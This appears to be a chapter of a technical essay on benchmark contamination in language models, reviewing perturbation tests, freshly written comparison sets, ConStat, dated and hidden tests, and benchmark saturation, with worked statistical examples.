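The gain from contamination can disappear and later return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained each on 25 billion more tokens, once with and once without leaked test questions. The contaminated runs included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, all within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models scored higher at first, but the gap was close to zero by the end.

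Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leaks. They used either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the contaminated model again led by more than 2 and up to 4 points. This is another reason to test the finished model as well as the base model.

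The individual gaps are not much larger than the expected noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for accuracies between 30% and 70%, the paper's error formula gives a margin of about 3.5 to 3.8 points. The formula leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen the margin, and doesn't account for both models answering the same questions, which would narrow it. The best evidence of a real effect is that nearly all the gaps were in the same direction.

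After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign that reinforcement learning turned the leak into more general ability. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because its questions are altered GSM8K questions, so the models may still have benefited from the leaked originals. The HumanEval result is harder to explain that way, although HumanEval's questions had the same format as the leaked MBPP questions.

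Post-training can also remove an advantage gained from exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems. This raised the probability of the test solutions in models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but lowered it in models trained on more, probably because fine-tuning overwrote the memorised solutions.

### Whether these results apply to large reasoning models

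The largest model in these pre-training experiments has 8 billion parameters. Leading models are larger, so they memorise from fewer copies, but they also train on much more text, which weakens the effect of each copy. A single copy of 10,000 multiple-choice questions made up about 0.003% of the training data for Bordt and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, the share would be about a thousand times smaller.

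Qwen2.5-Math-7B's recall of MATH-500 suggests that models do not always forget test items at that scale. The injection experiments used exact copies and added them mostly during pre-training. Real leaks may include many reworded copies and may enter during post-training, when little further training follows to erase them.

The number of points exposure adds also depends on the model's ability. Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models solved almost no MATH problems, so a contaminated model could score well only by reciting solutions, and its accuracy fell to almost zero when the wording or numbers changed. A model that already solves 90% of a benchmark can gain at most 10 points from exposure, but it may be able to use a partial memory that would be useless to a weaker model. It might remember which method worked, or recall the final answer and revise its reasoning until it reaches that answer.

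Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they can benefit from having seen a published solution without reproducing it. The sharp threshold near 100 copies and the steep decline with solution length both come from models that had to reproduce solutions from memory, so neither is a reliable guide to how much a reasoning model gains. Results from multiple-choice tests may not apply either, because they measure small shifts in probability between fixed options. To estimate the gain for a particular large model, its developer could add a random half of a new, unpublished test to the training data and compare the model's scores on the two halves after post-training.

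## Changing the questions and measuring the drop

Outsiders can run a perturbation test even though they can't add test questions to a company's training data. They alter the published questions and check whether a model does worse on the new versions. Most of the work is in determining whether a drop comes from the model having seen the original questions in training or from the altered questions being harder or less clear.

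### Choosing the changes

The auditor should decide which changes to make before running any model, to avoid choosing whichever one gives the largest drop. Auditors usually change the names, numbers, wording or order of multiple-choice options, or add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. These changes can reveal different kinds of memory. The table shows some of them applied to the baker problem (*A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each, then sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?*), along with one change that makes the original method fail.

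| Change | Altered text | Correct answer | Recalled answer | Recalled method, *a* × *b* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | A florist fills 6 vases with 8 roses each, then sells 15 roses | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Numbers | 9 rolls in each box | 39 | 33 | 39 |
| Irrelevant clause | 5 of the rolls have seeds | 33 | 33 | 33, or 28 if the model also subtracts the 5 |
| Method | The baker sells 3 boxes, not 15 rolls | 24 | 33 | 45 |

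Changing the names in a question does not reveal whether a model has memorised the answer or the method. Changing the numbers reveals a memorised answer but not a memorised method, and changing the question so that it needs a different method reveals both. In multiple-choice questions, reordering the options reveals that a model has memorised the letter of the correct option, but not that it has memorised the option's text.

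New numbers also need limits. Changing a problem to 68 boxes of 87 rolls keeps the story the same but makes the multiplication much harder. The new values should have about as many digits as the old ones and come from a range that includes the original values.

The auditor then writes several variants of each item, since a single variant may happen to be easy or hard. People who haven't seen the originals should solve the variants to check the answer key, rate the difficulty and point out anything unclear. The auditor removes faulty variants before looking at any model's results. The auditor must run the originals and variants with the same prompt, sampling temperature, reasoning effort, tools and rule for extracting the answer.

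### A paired comparison

Suppose an auditor writes five variants for each of 200 items and the model answers every question once.

| Original | Variants right, out of five | Number of items | Difference per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 150 | 0 |
| Right | 3 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Right | 1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The difference for each item is the model's score on the original (1 or 0) minus the share of the item's variants it got right. The model answers 90% of the originals and 83.6% of the variants correctly, so the average difference is 6.4 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.225, which gives a standard error of 0.225/√200, or 1.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 9.5 points.

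If the auditor had treated the two averages as coming from unrelated sets of items, the interval would have run from 0.4 to 12.4. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard item tends to be hard in every version. For the same reason, the 1,000 variant answers aren't 1,000 independent observations.

The interval shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, but not that exposure caused it. To test whether exposure did, the auditor needs a control, such as a model of similar ability that can't have seen the originals. If the control drops by 5 points on the same variants, exposure can explain only the remaining 1.4 points. If the control's drop is as uncertain as the first model's and the errors are independent, the interval for that remainder runs from about −3 to 6 points, so the remainder could easily be zero.

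### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbation test is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models and also made a version with an irrelevant clause in every question. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
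|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Accuracy stayed close to its original level when only the names changed, and fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The paper became a standard reference for that view, but both explanations soon met objections.

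One objection is that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. In a template the paper prints about a child's toys, the total is drawn from between 100 and 500, so the template cannot generate the original question, which has 62 toys. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three of this template's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, although it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

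Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps. If each problem needed four independent calculations, the chance of getting them all right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. That would explain about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

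### Whether the drops were larger than chance

Chance alone could explain some of the variation between sets of variants that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 questions, and the standard deviation between sets was 3.0 points. A model with a constant 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly would show a larger standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209/100), or 4.1 points.

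There are only 100 originals, so the scores on them are also uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on them, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

Even some of those results are doubtful, because Apple's figures seem to include copying errors. One of the three, the base version of Gemma 7B, appears to fall from 50% to 25.6%, but its mean and standard deviation on the variants are exactly the same as those of the instruction-tuned version, which scored only 33% on the originals. The base version of Llama 3 8B, the one model that improved, also has the same figures as its instruction-tuned version.

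In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a question would answer it correctly under any names, so treating its answers like coin tosses is misleading.

Ivanova and colleagues didn't have results for individual questions, so they couldn't make a paired comparison and may have missed real drops. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models and accounted for which template each question came from. They repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the templates, keeping each original together with its variants. Before any correction for testing 20 models, eight showed a significant change, but the base version of Gemma 7B did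 not. They also confirmed that, across the whole dataset, the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than in the originals. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The result also depended on the prompt. Each question came with eight worked examples, and Długosz and colleagues rewrote their solutions in four other formats, two of which asked for code. For five of the eight models, the change in score was not significant in any of the new formats. For Phi-2, it remained when the model wrote its solution in words but disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic.

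A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop. If the worked example above had 100 items instead of 200, its margin of error would be 4.4 points, so real drops of 2 or 3 points would usually go undetected. In the original study, 22 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than their average on the variants. This is weaker evidence for a general effect than the count suggests, because every model answered the same 100 originals, and if those questions had easier numbers, all the models would tend to score higher on them. The study is good evidence that a few small models lost accuracy when the questions changed, but weak evidence that contamination was the reason.

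### What counts as an irrelevant clause

The drop in scores from adding irrelevant clauses had stronger statistical support, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

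The weakness of this test is that someone reading a word problem reasonably expects each number to matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the test on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the author had Opus write new clauses for about 1,000 questions. Accuracy on these dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and judged only 117 of 945 to be irrelevant. For example, it rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which might well change the total. Accuracy on the remaining 117 questions dropped by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

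GPT-4o was the same version that Apple could have tested in 2024, so better models can't be the whole explanation. At least for GPT-4o, ambiguous clauses may have caused much of the original drop. I can't be sure without Apple's questions. The filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, such as a discount that applies only to larger orders. Opus, the other model that checked the clauses, would have kept 36% of them rather than 12%, but the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. Human checkers would have judged better what a reader could reasonably take a clause to mean.

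### Edits that make the old method fail

Most changes in GSM-Symbolic leave the solution method intact, so a model that has memorised the method can still solve the changed problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by editing 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method. A hard edit is also small, but the original method no longer works. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second person checked each answer.

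| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard edits, but the drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because those problems require more difficult mathematics by design. The wrong answers are more informative. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is now 1/36, because only the second presenter can sit in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

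Huang and colleagues put this question to the model 20 times. It was right half the time, and they attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion. They also read 20 of the errors that each of two models made on hard edits, and judged that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorisation. Because these samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 22% to 61% and 11% to 47%. Someone who had never seen the original problem could also misread the new condition and answer 1/12. To tell misreading from memorisation, an auditor could give the same hard problems to people or models that haven't seen the originals and count how often they give the original answer.

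The simple edits offer a cleaner comparison, because 164 of the problems came from MATH's official training set and 115 from its test set. After these edits, MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. If the edits had only made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both sets. Llama 3.1 8B shows a milder version of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rising slightly on the test problems.

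Developers are allowed to train on the official training problems, so neither result suggests cheating. The results show how an auditor can use a comparison group to identify a drop caused by exposure. The comparison would fail if the test problems had leaked too, because scores on both groups would then drop.

### Memorisation or unreliability

A model may also fail a variant because it answers inconsistently and sometimes fails any question, even the original. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one newly written question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

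The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 answers in total. If it is right *c* times out of six on one question, the chance that four of those answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The four questions' chances are then multiplied together. A single wrong answer among the 24 in a family gives 5/15 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 33%, although the model's ordinary accuracy on that family is 96%.

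The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail, but random errors would have caused a larger one. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, had a single-try accuracy of 96.8%, so with random errors it would have got all 16 right only 59% of the time. Its strict score was 85.8%, which means its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

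Little of this looks like memorisation of particular test questions. The first question in each family was new, so the models had no published original to remember, and the 12 best models did about as well on the variants as on the first questions. An AI model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to misreading an image and 8% to answering a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The errors in that 8% are the most likely to reflect memorisation, although the category also includes accepting a false premise.

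Inconsistency doesn't explain every wrong answer either. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. That variant must be harder than the others in some way, even though a manual check had found no change in its logic. The selection process may have favoured harder variants, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of seven earlier models had failed at least once. They also tested people only on the first question in each family, so nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right. On the questions they were tested on that are in the final benchmark, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the single-try accuracy of the best models.

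An audit should repeat the original questions as well as the variants. A model that gets an original right six times out of six but its variants only four times out of six may have been exposed to the original. A model that gets both right five times out of six is merely unreliable. With one try each, either model could get the original right and the variant wrong.

### When exposure causes no drop

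An altered benchmark must still test the same ability, but it must differ enough from the original that exposure to the original no longer helps. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) examines strategies for reducing contamination with both requirements in mind. A light rewording almost certainly tests the same ability, but a model trained on the original may still have an advantage. A heavier edit is more likely to remove that advantage, but also more likely to change the difficulty.

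Researchers can check both requirements by taking a model known not to have seen the benchmark and fine-tuning a copy on the original questions. The untouched model should get the same questions right in both versions of the benchmark. Equal average scores are not enough, since a model could score 80% on each version while failing different questions. The fine-tuned copy should score no higher on the altered version than the untouched model does.

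Paraphrasing a question can leave most of the advantage of having seen it. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, most of the gain from exposure carried over to paraphrases. Changing the numbers may not be enough either. When Huang and colleagues included the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly every model did better on simple edits of the problem. A model that remembers the solution from training could benefit in the same way and show no drop.

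On the hard edits, the original solution helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and the net gain was less than 5 points for most models. This kind of help therefore raises scores less on hard edits, but hard edits need an unexposed control even more, because they deliberately change the difficulty.

The variants may also have been in the training data. Apple published GSM-Symbolic's templates and 5,000 generated questions, so later models may have been trained on them. Even a model that wasn't may have been trained on many other word problems with the same structure, in which case a stable score shows only that it can handle that structure.

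An auditor can guard against leaked variants by generating new ones after the model's training cutoff and keeping them private. This doesn't help if the model was trained on the underlying pattern, because every variant has the same pattern as its original. To test for that, the auditor needs edits that change the solution method, or questions written from scratch.

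## Comparing with new or hidden questions

An auditor can write a second test using the same method as the first, instead of altering the published questions. Most of the effort goes into making the two tests equally hard. If they are, a model that has the ability should score about the same on both, while one that relies on having seen the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

### GSM1k

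In 2024 the data company Scale AI built such a test for GSM8K, called GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. A second annotator then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This check removed about a third of the 2,108 drafts. After a further audit, the researchers removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more errors with large numbers. This left 1,205 problems.

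Annotators could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When asked to find the one GSM1k problem in a set with four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 problems, so the tests could still differ modestly in difficulty. The Claude models provide better evidence. They did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so the new problems can't have been much harder for every model.

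Other models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on it, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a single model with 60% accuracy, the gap has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so a drop across a whole family is stronger evidence of a real difference than one model's 3-point drop. Even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

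To test whether memorisation explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned them higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but its analysis section gives it as the correlation itself. If the analysis section is right, the square is 0.13, and this sign of memorisation accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the ranking of gaps.

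Some models didn't fit the pattern. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test questions the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the questions high probabilities but had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on the benchmark, either of which could raise a score without any test questions leaking.

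### ImageNetV2, where scores fell but the order held

A similar test in image recognition found a large drop in accuracy even though memorisation was an unlikely cause. For almost a decade, developers had tuned their models against the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

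Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

drop = (old score − old average) + (old average − new average) + (new average − new score).

The "old average" is the model's accuracy over every item the original recipe could have produced, and the "new average" is the same for the new recipe. Tuning to the particular test items or memorising them would raise the first part. The second part comes from differences between the recipes. The third is chance, which could explain only about 1 point here.

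Newer models lost slightly less than older ones. They should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop, because developers had had longer to tune them. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that causes the same drop in every model, but they think the new images were harder.

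The researchers could produce drops in score of very different sizes by changing how they picked the images. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of online workers who agreed that it showed the named object.

| New images chosen | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those with at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
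| By highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels. Scores fell by 11.8 points on the set whose agreement was closest to the original images' 71%, so matching one measure of difficulty did not make the tests equally hard. An auditor with one model and one new test could not tell whether such a drop came from a harder test or from contamination.

### ConStat

The remedy is to check whether a model's score drops more than other models' scores do. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test and defines a model as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference test would predict. Under this definition, a model might be contaminated because its developer picked the version with the best benchmark score. The definition excludes a model that trained on the test questions but does equally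 well on new ones.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a set of reference models on both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each test and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on, even where the two scores belong to different models. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Find the suspect model's reference score on the curve and read off the benchmark score it predicts. The actual score minus the predicted one is the estimated inflation, δ.
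4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see how much δ varies.

Suppose the curve matches a reference test score of 50% to a benchmark score of 60%, and 62% to 70%. A suspect model scores 56% on the reference test, halfway between those two reference scores, so a straight line predicts 65% on the benchmark. If it scores 78%, δ is 13 points. The raw gap between the model's two scores is 22 points, but 9 of those points arise because the reference test is harder. If the resampled estimates average 13 points and 95% of them are below 21, the lower bound is 2 × 13 − 21 = 5 points, which is above zero, so *p* is below 0.05.

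Dekoninck and colleagues tried this on 61 small models that they had deliberately contaminated. With new questions as the reference test, ConStat detected 98% of the models, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. With reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. For GSM8K models detected both ways, the estimate was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones, which fits the earlier finding that much of the benefit of exposure carries over to paraphrases. These detection rates don't measure how often the test would flag a clean model.

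Among public models, Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, an estimated 8.3 points more than predicted from its results on new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. GSM1k, whose questions were written by people, had also suggested inflated scores for the Mistral family. When the reference test was MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the estimated excess for Phi-2 on GSM8K was 39.5 points. The researchers suspect that much of this excess came from a difference in format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while their version of MathQA required an immediate choice between options. Their definition still counts the excess as contamination, which is a good reason to match the format of the two tests.

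The result also depends on the reference models. If exposure to the benchmark has raised all their scores by 5 points, a suspect model with the same gain will appear uncontaminated. Questions written by a language model may be easier for that model, so they are a poor test of it.

### Tests with a date

A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist when it was trained. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems come out. Its 2025 tests covered seven competitions and 162 problems, and the leaderboard flags every model released after the competition it was tested on. A release date is a safer guide to whether a model could have seen the problems than a stated training cutoff, which may not cover post-training.

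Contest organisers check that problems are original, but Balunovic and colleagues found that versions of some AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. An auditor should therefore search online for each problem as well as check its date.

Contests are also short. MathArena gives each model four tries at every problem and computes the margin of error as if all the answers were independent. For a model with 90% accuracy on 30 problems, that gives a standard error of 2.7 points. If the four tries at each problem always agreed, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the standard error for accuracy on new problems of the same kind would be 5.5 points.

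LiveCodeBench does the same for programming. It records when each contest problem was published, so an evaluator can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Suppose a model solves 60% of the earlier problems and 45% of the later ones. The later problems may be harder. If an older model, released before any of the problems were published, falls from 50% to 44% on the same two groups, about 6 points of the newer model's 15-point drop probably reflect difficulty, and the other 9 may reflect exposure to the earlier problems during training.

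Forecasting tests are a stricter check on memorisation, because nobody knows the answers when the models respond. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI bots and professional forecasters, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (*p* = 0.935). Those two figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the result doesn't show which team is better. In the second quarter of 2025, about a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points, a statistically significant difference, and the bots can't have improved since then by recalling outcomes.

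The drawback is that results take weeks or months to arrive. Comparisons between seasons also involve different questions, and the best bots do not represent bots in general. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

### Hidden tests and how they leak

An evaluator who can't keep writing questions can keep the existing ones secret. Balunovic and colleagues point out that secrecy is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. Outsiders also can't check the results of a secret test, and its owners may give some companies more access than others.

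First Proof, a test of research mathematics, avoids some of this by hiding its problems only until it has used them. Its *Third Batch* (2026) consisted of ten problems that mathematicians had solved without making their solutions public. In early October, five AI systems had 24 hours each to work on them, and the organisers then published the problems, proofs and referees' reports. According to First Proof (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten and the best system solved nine. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results, though a proof may still borrow an argument from published work, and referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers. Ten problems also give only a rough estimate, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

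Longer-lived secret tests can leak in several ways. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k and held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. The questions may also come from public material, as in the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports. Talwar (2026) adds in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that a hidden test can leak through repeated measurement alone.

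Someone who knows nothing about a subject and never sees the answers can still score well above chance on a hidden test if they can submit many times and see their total scores. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and they submit 400 sheets of random answers. They reverse all the answers on each sheet that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question. Nearly every sheet is now right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into an expected score of about 69%. A developer who tries many versions of a model on the same test and keeps the highest scorer gains in the same way, though usually by much less.

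The Ladder, a method by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, limits what people can learn about hidden answers from their scores by reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Random answers would almost never do so, and whoever submitted them would learn almost nothing. Limiting the number of submissions also helps.

### Do private tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, which seems to suggest that secrecy achieves little. People have summarised this finding as private benchmarks saturating just as fast.

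Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. The study therefore can't show that privacy makes no difference to saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues' measure also reflects how close the top models' scores are, rather than contamination. For each benchmark, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, then compute exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the top scores are close together. Models can score similarly on a secret test because they have all learned the task. Contamination can also spread the scores out, if only one developer's training data contained the questions.

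The index also depends heavily on a choice about sample size. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks don't dominate, which means it treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. The top five models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92, or "very high" saturation. If the formula counted all 500 problems, the index would be 0.14, or "low". Akhtar and colleagues report that the order of the benchmarks stays fairly stable under this change, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. Their headline figure, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, is therefore less secure than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

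The study does support a warning to test makers that a secret test can stop being useful even if its questions never leak. It gives no reason to think publishing the questions is harmless.

### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and as having studied why they drive progress anyway. His case is that a benchmark's ranking of models can stay informative after its scores have stopped being accurate. ImageNetV2 is the classic example, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how it could happen. Give each AI model a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the questions have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

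accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. Both scores fall, the stronger model's falls less, and the order stays the same.

Unequal exposure to the first test can change the ranking. If the weaker model has seen that test and performs on it as if its skill were 1.7, it scores 89% and takes the lead, although it would still get only 64% on the second. The GSM1k gaps ranged from about zero to 8 points, so two models a few points apart on GSM8K could easily be in the wrong order. Xiao and Cheng found that rankings barely change on newly generated questions, but this is still possible, because when models vary widely in ability, the overall order can stay nearly the same even if models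 with similar scores swap places. Rankings also lose their meaning when the top scores are too close together, as on MATH-500, where the first and fifth models were five questions apart.

A buyer who needs to know how often a model will be right can't get that from a ranking. Talwar proves that if the model may have trained on the test questions, and the evaluator sees only its answers to them, the evaluator can accurately estimate that rate only when a small number of distinct inputs make up most of the model's work. A transit agency's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, since passengers keep asking the price of a monthly pass. It doesn't matter if that question was in the training data, and leaving it out of the test would make the estimate worse. But few new mathematics problems recur, so the evaluator has to find fresh questions or, for some kinds of task, check the model's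 answers against one another on new inputs.

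## Gains that reach unseen questions of the same benchmark but go no further

Fresh questions can show that a model didn't simply memorise the old answers, but not how much it trained on questions of the same kind. A model trained on reworded copies of half a benchmark may also improve on the other half, which it has never seen in any form. Shallow generalisation is a gain that reaches such unseen questions but not related benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for texts that might cause it. They then fine-tuned models on texts of that kind to see how far the gains spread.

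### Searching by meaning

The texts they were looking for are semantic duplicates, which n-gram rules usually miss. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding search instead. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

(*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

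which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

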